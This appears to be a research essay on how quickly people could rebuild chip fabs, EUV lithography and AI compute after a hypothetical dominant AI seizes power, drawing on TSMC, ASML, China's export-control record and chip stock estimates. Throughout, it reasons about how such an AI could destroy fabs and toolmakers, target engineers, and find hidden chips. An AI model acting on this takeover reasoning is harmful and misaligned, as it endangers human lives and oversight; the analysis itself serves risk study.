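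An experienced company can build a fab fairly quickly. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from breaking ground to production was 682 days, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Japan averaged 584 days, Taiwan 654 and the United States 736.

Most of those fabs were simpler than today's. A large modern fab can hold 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections to power, gases and other supplies. Semiconductor Digest reports that American fabs take 38 months from design and permits to the first wafers, while one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months. TSMC still seems able to build that fast in Taiwan. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (October 2026) reported plans for a fab that would start production in the first half of 2028.

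TSMC's first fab in Arizona was slower. Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab* dates the start of construction to April 2021, the finished structure to July 2022 and the arrival of the first machines to December 2022. Volume production began around the end of 2024. The structure took 15 months to build. Reaching volume production then took about twice as long, as engineers installed the machines and adjusted them until the line reliably made working chips.

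The case study *Arizona's Search for Balance* (2026) reports that TSMC's Arizona fab started roughly a year late, partly because of a shortage of workers. But its early yields were about as good as those in Taiwan. TSMC could evidently move a difficult process to another continent when it had its own engineers to do it.

The second Arizona fab will take even longer. TSMC had already begun building it by December 2022 and expected production in 2026, according to EP&T Magazine's *TSMC chip fab underway in Arizona* (2022). TSMC finished the structure in 2025 but now aims for volume production in the second half of 2027, GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports. It is due to move in the machines in the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Leaving a finished building without machines for a year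 suggests that TSMC was not building as fast as it could.

Intel's project in Ohio is a more extreme case. In January 2022, Intel announced two fabs there, at a cost of $20 billion, with production planned for 2025. It later moved the date to 2026 and then to 2030. *Arizona's Search for Balance* attributes the delay partly to the small local chip industry, but Intel was also short of money and cut 15,000 jobs. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how quickly people could build a fab if they needed one urgently.

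Rapidus in Japan is closer to a fresh start. It was founded in 2022, broke ground in September 2023 and had working prototype transistors by July 2025. It aims to begin mass production in 2027. But Rapidus licensed its process from IBM and sent its engineers to IBM's laboratory in New York State to learn it. It also bought its EUV machine from ASML. Even if it meets its target, it will show only that a new company can reach the leading edge in about five years with extensive help from established ones.

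### What would replacing Taiwan cost?

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that replacing the output of Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion.

TSMC's spending in Arizona offers a rough check. According to TSMC, the plan has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) says this will pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants. That is an average of about $22 billion each. The City of Phoenix reports that the announced fabs will have around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below. It is unclear whether this figure includes the latest $100 billion of investment. If it does, building the other 70% at the same price would cost about $620 billion. If it doesn't, the cost would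 be about $385 billion.

Large governments could afford these sums, and Arizona is an expensive place to build. Time would be a bigger obstacle than money. CNAS estimates that a new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and much of that time goes into building the dust-free clean rooms. All these estimates assume that the builders can buy chipmaking machines.

Even with its factories intact, ASML could not quickly replace every EUV machine in the world. *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), a history published by ASML, reports that chipmakers had 127 of the latest generation in use at the end of 2021. If sales since then averaged a little under 50 a year, as they did in 2024 and 2025, there were roughly 300 by the end of 2025, and making that many again at that rate would take more than six years. When ASML tried to raise its output from 40 machines a year to about 60 in 2022, the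 main difficulty was getting its suppliers to expand too.

### How long did EUV take?

If the dominant AI also destroyed ASML and its main suppliers, people would have to relearn how to make ASML's lithography machines. Each one has over 100,000 components, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026).

The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s and was met with scepticism. ASML started its own programme in 1997 and shipped its first prototypes in 2006. It delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 and the first production model in 2013. The first product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who had led the programme from the start, once predicted volume production for 2006 and later admitted he was 13 years off.

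The light source for EUV machines took much longer to develop than the optics, which ASML had expected to be the hardest part. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss solved the mirror problem fairly early. The light source fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, hitting each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. Chipmakers needed 250 watts of this light to process 125 wafers an hour, and for years ASML could not produce that much.

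The tin also splashed onto the mirror that collects the light, so the mirror had to be replaced. Engineers from ASML and TSMC worked on this together at TSMC. They redesigned the droplet generator to make droplets half the size, which gave as much light with less debris. Their goal was to process 500 wafers a day for a month.

ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. Works in Progress cites estimates that the whole industry had spent over $20 billion by 2014.

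A second attempt could take less time. EUV research was often short of money or support. American budget cuts nearly ended the government's programme in 1996, and in 2001 ASML assigned only a small group to build the prototype. In 2012 ASML sold 23% of itself to Intel, TSMC and Samsung to keep funding the work. Much of the delay after 2010 came from making the machines productive enough to be affordable. People who wanted a few thousand accelerators at any price could put up with a slow, unreliable machine like the one Samsung received in 2010. But even that machine took ASML 13 years, and Samsung had its own engineers to work out how to use it.

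### Why are the engineers hard to replace?

Much of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, skill that people and teams have but nobody has fully written down. In a fab, it matters most for raising the yield, the share of chips that work. A new process may ruin most of the chips on each wafer. Engineers measure the defects, work out which of hundreds of steps caused them, adjust that step and try again. An experienced engineer may recognise a pattern of defects from an earlier process, while a beginner with the same measurements has to test one explanation after another.

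Intel had such trouble moving processes between plants that it adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!". Each new fab duplicates the one that developed the process, down to details such as the length of pipes, because nobody can be sure which details affect the yield. TSMC moved people as well, sending American recruits to Taiwan for training and bringing so many experienced staff to Arizona that they made up about half the workforce there in 2024.

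Most of TSMC's experience is still in Taiwan, where 87% of its more than 83,000 employees work, according to SemiAnalysis. Yadav and Reason suggest that Taiwan might be able to keep its fabs from being useful to an invader by evacuating a crucial subset of the staff, even if the machines were intact. But they note that this would work only if someone could identify the irreplaceable people, and if engineers from other chipmakers could not do their jobs. They leave open how hard the expertise would be to replace.

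In the best-known study of losing such knowledge, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. People could build them again, but it would be more like reinventing them than following a recipe.

Their main evidence is how long it took to copy the first atomic bombs. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on that project.

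The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country had to build a whole plutonium industry after a devastating war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Dennis, describes a case closer to pure design. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, the designers there had all the written knowledge of the first one at Los Alamos. Their first two tests still failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. But they were also trying new designs and materials, so inexperience was not the only reason.

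Dennis accepts that tacit knowledge matters but doubts that losing it would stop a determined country. He calls its absence a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, because people can relearn the skills through trial and error. He also points out that equipment can replace skill. Copying DNA in a laboratory used to take a technician with "golden hands", but now anyone who can use the machine can do it. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly.

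A new fab can buy much of the knowledge it needs, because lithography machines are built with decades of their makers' skill. But if the makers are gone too, that advantage lasts only until the surviving machines break. Unlike a crude bomb, which only has to work once, a fab must also repeat hundreds of steps on wafer after wafer with very few mistakes.

### One timeline with the engineers and one without

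Suppose the dominant AI destroys every leading-edge fab, every EUV machine and the plants of ASML and Zeiss. Older fabs and their DUV machines survive, and nobody interferes with the rebuilding. In one case, the engineers survive. In the other, everyone who has worked in leading-edge chipmaking or built EUV machines is dead, but people who worked in older fabs are alive.

| Stage | Engineers survive | Engineers lost |
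|---|---|---|
| Put up a building and clean room | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Install the machines and reach a usable yield | 2 to 3 years | 4 to 7 years |
| **Total using old DUV machines** | **3 to 5 years** | **6 to 10 years** |
| Make EUV machines again | 4 to 6 years | 10 to 20 years |
| **Total using new EUV machines** | **6 to 9 years** | **12 to 23 years** |

The figures for rebuilding with DUV machines and surviving engineers are based on the record in Arizona. The other figures are guesses, since nobody has had to restart an industry like this. The range of 10 to 20 years for making EUV machines again without the engineers is based on the 13 years ASML took to reach its 2010 machine and the 22 it took to reach a product. Both EUV totals allow only two to three years for installing the machines and raising the yield, because the new chipmakers could practise on DUV machines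 while they waited.

The DUV totals matter more for a rival AI, because a fab with only DUV machines could in principle make chips like the A100. If those chips were good enough, destroying leading-edge chipmaking would gain the dominant AI as little as three years. Killing the engineers as well might double the delay, so an AI that wanted more time would have more reason to target people than buildings. But even the longest estimate in the table is about one generation, in line with Yudkowsky's guess.

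More money could pay for several fabs at once, so that one failure mattered less, and for many experiments side by side. It could do little to change the order of the work, because the machines need a finished clean room and the engineers need working machines to learn on. A leading-edge wafer takes about three months to process. Engineers can test some changes on partly finished wafers, but they get only about four chances a year to see how a change early in the process affects the finished chip. Training people also takes time. According to Dennis, an American weapons laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good bomb designer.

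### What would make the second time faster?

Unlike the first developers, people rebuilding the industry would know what works. Early EUV researchers tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nanometres before settling on 13.5. Others pursued electron beams and ion beams. Nikon worked for years on a method using 157-nanometre light, which required lenses made from a brittle crystal, and abandoned it in 2005. A second attempt could skip all of this work. China, which is trying to build its own EUV machine, already has this advantage.

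Patents, papers and manuals would help too, if the dominant AI had not found and deleted them. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* notes that although one company sells the machines, the research community and the supply chain are spread around the world. So some people who know about EUV light sources or mirrors have never worked for ASML or Zeiss, and an attack on those companies could miss them. Engineers could also take wrecked machines apart to see how they were made.

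Old DUV machines may be the most valuable thing to survive, because they would let people make useful chips years before anyone rebuilt an EUV machine. Even broken DUV machines could supply spare parts.

AI models that people had kept on their own computers could speed up the work further, perhaps by a lot. They could search millions of pages of technical documents, look for patterns in defects and teach recruits things that once took years to learn beside an experienced engineer. Today's models can also suggest what to try next, unlike the programs used by the nuclear weapons designers whom Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed in the 1990s. Those programs only simulated explosions, and the designers insisted that human judgement was still necessary. With better suggestions, engineers would run fewer failed experiments, though each wafer would still take about three months to make.

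## What do US export controls on China show?

Since 2019 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. This is the best real-world test of denying an opponent advanced chips, although a dominant AI could go much further. American officials can forbid sales and prosecute smugglers, but they can't seize the machines in Chinese chip factories.

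### The rules and their gaps

The US introduced the controls in stages. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) describes the first ones, and a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP covers the later ones. The committee, a group of American lawmakers who investigate competition with China's Communist Party, wants stricter controls.

| Date | What the US government did | What Chinese companies could still get |
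|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cut the phone and chip company Huawei off from American technology, and persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China | Almost everything else, for companies other than Huawei |
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of tools for making advanced chips | Slightly slower Nvidia chips and most DUV machines |
| October 2023 | Extended the rules to many of those slower chips | Weaker chips, and rented chips in other countries |
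| January 2025 | Told foreign chipmakers to check whom they were making advanced chips for | Chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| January 2026 | Began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100 | Up to about a million H200s |

According to the committee, the controls are much narrower than people often think. The ban on EUV machines has held, partly because it covers all of China and only one company makes them. The rules on DUV machines mostly covered particular Chinese fabs, so other fabs bought as many as they could. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. In 2024, Chinese companies spent $38 billion with the major foreign toolmakers.

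The 2026 rule on the H200 greatly loosened the controls. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy before the rule. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the rule would allow sales of just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese fabs were likely to make that year. The Chinese government has also limited these imports, because it wants its companies to use Chinese chips. It has reportedly told some of them to buy a minimum number of domestic chips before they can import foreign ones.

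### What can Chinese companies make?

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes 7-nanometre-class chips on ASML's DUV machines. Its most advanced process, N+3, is still in that class. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3. SMIC had packed the transistors more tightly than before, but the chip was still much less energy-efficient than foreign ones. SemiAnalysis thought the Pro version, released in late 2025, performed about as well as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

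The committee puts the yield of Huawei's Ascend accelerators at 5% to 20%, compared with 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. SMIC is also short of capacity. Liang and Li (2026) argue that this shortage holds China back more than any weakness in chip design, in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*.

American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, is roughly comparable to the H100, so a year's output would be about 13% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre. That is very little for a country trying to lead in AI. But a year's output is still about twice the number of chips xAI used to train Grok 4, and a rival AI might need only one project of that size.

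However, much of what went into these accelerators came from abroad. TSMC made nearly three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, for a Chinese design firm called Sophgo, which passed them on to Huawei. If each accelerator uses two dies, that is enough for almost 1.5 million accelerators, or more than seven years of production at the 2025 rate. The committee adds that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip has found stockpiled foreign components.

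High-bandwidth memory is another weak point. China made almost none in 2025, and the committee expects its 2026 output to be enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's accelerators. Even so, Huawei's next accelerator should be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*.

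### Chinese lithography machines

Chinese companies already mass-produce good machines for etching, cleaning and coating wafers, but they have had much more trouble with lithography. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion DUV machines in July 2026. Immersion machines print finer patterns by using a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, and SMIC needs them for its 7-nanometre-class chips. So far, the new machines are going through tests for 28-nanometre chips, which are several generations older than those.

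*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. An analyst at the bank UBS thinks China's toolmakers are about where ASML was in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. China may be two to five years away from mass-producing immersion machines.

It is also unclear how many of these machines' parts are Chinese. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the main machine SMIC is testing has projection lenses from Zeiss, though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Another Shanghai toolmaker, SMEE, claims that more than 90% of the key components in its machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*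 (2026), but the rest could include the parts that are hardest to replace.

Five machines a year might be enough to train a rival AI, though they would be negligible for a commercial chip industry. Suppose each machine exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs half the time, and each wafer needs 35 exposures. Five machines could then process about 60,000 wafers a year. If each wafer has room for 60 large processors and one in ten works, that makes 360,000 processors, or 180,000 accelerators with two processors each. These inputs are guesses, and the Chinese machines may never print patterns fine enough for such processors. But people who needed only one big training run could manage with a tiny fraction of ASML's output.

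China is much further from having a working EUV machine. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that a Huawei executive confirmed in October 2026 that the country is developing one. James notes that the existing prototype has not made any chips. Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) describes a separate light source from the start-up Langdao Silex. It produces 15 watts, which is 6% of the 250 watts that chipmakers wanted from ASML.

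Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, points out that China announced a DUV machine with some fanfare a few years ago, but there has been no word since of its use in mass production.

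If these experts are right, China will have gone more than 17 years without EUV after losing access to it in 2019, despite having a lot of money and being able to buy ordinary industrial parts from all over the world. This fits the earlier guess that making EUV machines again without the engineers would take 10 to 20 years.

### Smuggled and rented chips

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never before acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were reaching China this way. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them to China. He also said that smuggling was too complex for any company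 to stop alone.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. They allegedly fooled auditors with dummy servers and false documents. For scale, the Chinese company ByteDance is reportedly getting the use of about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a project in Malaysia that costs a little over $2.5 billion. In another case, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia H100 and H200 chips with a made-up brand name and shipped them as "adapters".

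Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. An American official said in February 2026 that the AI company DeepSeek was using banned Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs of which chips it had used.

ByteDance's project in Malaysia is legal because the controls restrict where chips go but do little to limit who uses them over the internet. Alibaba has reportedly trained its Qwen models in South-East Asia for the same reason. Tang and Tran call renting chips remotely "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import them. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would let the government restrict such rentals too.

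### How far behind are the models?

The best Chinese AI models are only months behind, even though Chinese hardware is years behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through their developers. For each open-weight model, it finds the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a common index.

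On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. This gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

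Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a gap of four to six months on public sets, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen, so the private tests are probably the fairer comparison. But that analysis is older than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than every closed model except one on another index (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

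Raschka also warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the real gap larger. But he was comparing open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, and a Chinese company could have a closed model better than Kimi. The best Chinese models are probably between three months and a year behind the best American ones.

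### Did the controls slow down AI?

There is good evidence that the controls set Chinese hardware back by years. Without them, SMIC would almost certainly have bought EUV machines, and Chinese companies would have filled their data centres with Nvidia's newest chips. China was already behind in 2019, though, so the controls can't explain the whole gap.

The controls have also given Chinese suppliers more customers. James (2026) argues in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that American sanctions gave SMIC a captive market for AI chips. The company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that 90.8% of SMIC's third-quarter revenue came from China. Chinese chipmakers used to have little reason to buy unproven local machines when they could get better ones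 from ASML, but the share of domestic equipment in Chinese fabs rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025.

Judging by the models, all this made little difference to AI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that he was surprised the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers had. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon faces no export controls and designs its own accelerators, so access to chips evidently isn't all that determines a model's quality.

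But Chinese developers had many advanced chips, so their progress doesn't show that people can build frontier AI without them. They used chips they had bought before the rules tightened, chips that the rules still allowed, smuggled chips and rented ones. They also trained their models on the answers of the better American models they were competing with. This is called "distillation", and it can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had done this through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

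The House committee concludes that China could not have a competitive AI industry without Western machines, chips, memory and models. The committee has a political reason to say so, since it is arguing for tighter controls, and Chinese engineers have found ways to get more out of each chip. But its evidence that China has been getting these supplies from abroad is strong. Measuring China's lag in months also leaves out differences in quantity. A country with few chips might train one excellent model but be unable to run many copies of it or try as many experiments for the next one.

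US export controls slowed Chinese chipmaking but had only a small effect on Chinese AI, because they left China many other ways to get computing power. How far Chinese AI would have fallen behind without those alternatives is still unknown.

### Would a dominant AI do better?

A dominant AI could do several things that the American government can't. First, it could use force to remove or destroy machines that are already in place. American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check what a Chinese fab is doing with its tools. They may wait weeks or months for it, and they are escorted during the visit. Meanwhile, Chinese fabs have upgraded old ASML machines with second-hand parts and kept making 7-nanometre chips.

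An AI that seized power would also face no lobbying. China is the biggest market for chipmaking tools, so the companies that sell them have a strong reason to oppose tighter rules. The US government also earns money from chip sales, because H200s bound for China must pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff. Nvidia also has allies in the White House. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that when Huang briefly lost his job in November 2026, President Trump called him twice, and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. A dominant AI might want chips for itself, but it would have no reason to sell them to people who could use them against it.

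People suppressed by a dominant AI would be much worse off than China. They could not buy $38 billion worth of foreign tools a year or rent accelerators in Malaysia, and nobody would be making new Nvidia chips for them to smuggle. They would also have no frontier company's models to copy, unless the dominant AI made the mistake of answering their questions. China's government protects its fabs and pays for failed attempts, and it can build in the open, whereas survivors of a takeover might have to hide a clean room, its power supply and hundreds of machines.

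China's record is therefore a poor guide to how quickly people could recover, and probably makes recovery look much faster than it would be. The lithography programmes are the most relevant part, because Chinese engineers had to build their own replacements for foreign machines. After years of work, they can make a handful of DUV machines, possibly with German lenses, but no useful EUV machine. This supports the view that destroying the toolmakers as well as the fabs would give the dominant AI many more years.

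The comparison could be too pessimistic in one respect. People who wanted a single rival AI could use machines that are too slow and costly for Chinese companies, which have to compete.

Smuggling also suggests that a dominant AI might struggle to find every chip. Advanced accelerators are small and valuable, and a few relabelled boxes or dummy servers were enough to fool people whose job was to find smuggled chips. Tang and Tran report that early tracking systems can still locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles. Nvidia's own software can identify the country some of its newest chips are in, but can't switch them off. A dominant AI could search far more thoroughly than customs officers, and a large group of chips in use is hard to hide, but chips switched off in a warehouse would be much harder to find. Stopping production wouldn't remove those chips.

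## What could people still do with existing chips and models?

Closing every fab would stop the supply of new chips, but people would still have all the working chips already made (the installed base). This stock is large, and most of it was made recently.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that companies had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later put the figure at about 20 million by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running by then.

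Capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, though growth has slowed recently. Its *AI chips* reported 2.6-fold growth in a year in November 2026. At that rate, the total would have risen from about 16 million in September 2025 to roughly 40 million in September 2026, and more than 60% of it would be less than a year old.

### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A dominant AI could locate most of these chips using a few companies' records.

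However, even a small remainder would be a lot of computing power. If the dominant AI seized the 99 large data centres that Epoch AI has identified, people would still have about 22 million of the 40 million H100-equivalents. If it took everything the five companies own, they would have about 12 million. If it found 99% of all chips, people would have 400,000 H100-equivalents left, and if it found 99.9%, they would have 40,000.

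Seizing only the computers that frontier developers use would also miss most of the stock. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest runs smaller companies' models or systems that choose advertisements and videos. Some of those systems are large transformers, so the engineers who run them have many of the skills needed to train a frontier model.

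The chips that the five big companies don't own belong to smaller cloud firms, Chinese companies, AI developers, governments and universities, among others. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists some of their clusters, which are groups of accelerators that work together. The cloud firm Voltage Park has 24,000 accelerators, the German supercomputer JUPITER has 23,536 and Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 in Munich. Clusters in India and South Korea have around 1,000 each. A dominant AI could find all of these easily because their owners have announced them.

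But published lists cover only a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 900,000 A100s sold in 2022 and 2023, and 3.6 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024. Air Street Press accounts for only about 41,000 A100s and 461,000 chips of the H100's generation. Most of the others are probably in the data centres of cloud companies that don't publish their numbers, so they are easier to find than this comparison suggests. Still, OpenAI probably used 25,000 A100s for GPT-4, which is less than 3% of the number sold in those two years.

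These older chips would also be the easiest to hide. They usually come in servers of eight, which a few people can lift into a van. Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks are too heavy for that and need liquid cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the kind of chips used in these racks already made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. As their share grows, more of that capacity will be in places that are hard to hide.

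The dominant AI could not find every chip from sales records. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled accelerators out of its figures for China. The AI would have to trace those through middlemen who have tried to hide where they went.

### Gaming cards and older chips

These totals exclude gaming cards because Epoch AI counts only chips made specifically for AI. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly for gaming. Nvidia's RTX 4090, its best gaming card from 2022 until early 2025, has about a sixth of an H100's theoretical speed and 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80.

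Most gamers have much slower cards. If people own 100 million usable cards, each with a fortieth of an H100's speed, their combined capacity equals that of 2.5 million H100s, or about 6% of the 40 million. The number of cards and their speed are both guesses, but they suggest that gaming cards hardly matter while people still control the data centres. If the dominant AI had taken 99% of the accelerators, though, gaming cards would have about six times the capacity of the remaining accelerators, and the cards would be in tens of millions of homes.

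Researchers already use gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. Air Street Press counts how often AI papers mention each chip and projects 6,557 mentions of the RTX 4090 in 2026, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 together. The A100 comes first with 15,327, although it is a six-year-old design made with a 7-nanometre process. Mentions are a poor guide to a project's size, and much academic work needs only a few chips, but the counts show that people can do useful AI research on hardware far from the leading edge.

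### How quickly would the chips wear out?

AI chips generally last for several years, according to Epoch AI, but the exact figures are disputed. A company may scrap a working chip to save money, because a newer one does more with the same electricity. People who could not get newer chips would keep the old ones until they broke.

Some of the best public evidence on chip failures comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024. In 54 days it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly 200 of them caused by faults in the chips or their memory. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 8% or 9% of its chips a year. The true loss was probably lower, since engineers can often restart or repair a faulty chip. But these chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often.

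The table shows how many of 40 million H100-equivalents would still work at different rates of loss, if nobody made any more and the dominant AI left them alone.

| Lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 25 million | 16 million | 6 million |
| 20% | 13 million | 4 million | 460,000 |
| 30% | 7 million | 1.1 million | 32,000 |

Even if 20% of the chips failed every year, people would still have enough after two decades to match the training run for Grok 4 in about a month. They would also need working power supplies, network switches and cooling pumps, but they could take parts from broken machines or make simpler replacements. Spare chips kept switched off would probably last longer. So the dominant AI could not simply wait for the existing chips to wear out, since people might have built new fabs by then.

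### How much could a hidden group train?

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so a well-run project might get 40% of that speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. One H100-equivalent therefore performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a year

If people hid 0.1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January estimate, they would have 15,000, enough to perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is nearly twice what it takes to train a typical recent frontier model. If the total were 40 million, 0.1% would be enough to match Grok 4's training run in a year.

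A group with only 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s is the most that the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed agreement would let anyone run without monitoring.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP a year | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | Time to match Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 5 years | 100 years | 2,500 years |
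| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 weeks | 19 months | 40 years |
| 15,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 2 days | 6 weeks | 2.6 years |
| 40,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 17 hours | 2 weeks | 1 year |

Later projects would take less time than this, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability. Training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, could also cut the times by up to half. But the table covers only the final training run, and people would need more computing power for experiments beforehand.

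People would also need electricity to run the chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. At that rate, 15,000 chips would need 21 megawatts, as much as about 20,000 American homes. If the chips were all in one building, they would be fairly easy to find. If people divided them into groups of 16, there would be about 940 sites, each using as much power as 20 homes. The dominant AI would then have to tell these sites apart from a huge number of shops and workshops.

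The most important assumption is that scattered chips can work together. If they can't, 940 groups of 16 chips would be separate projects, each needing at least a century to match GPT-4.

### Can people train a large model over the internet?

Accelerators in a data centre pool their results after every small adjustment to the weights, which would be far too slow over the internet. A model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes if each weight uses two bytes. Sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. Sending it 100,000 times in one training run would take more than three and a half years.

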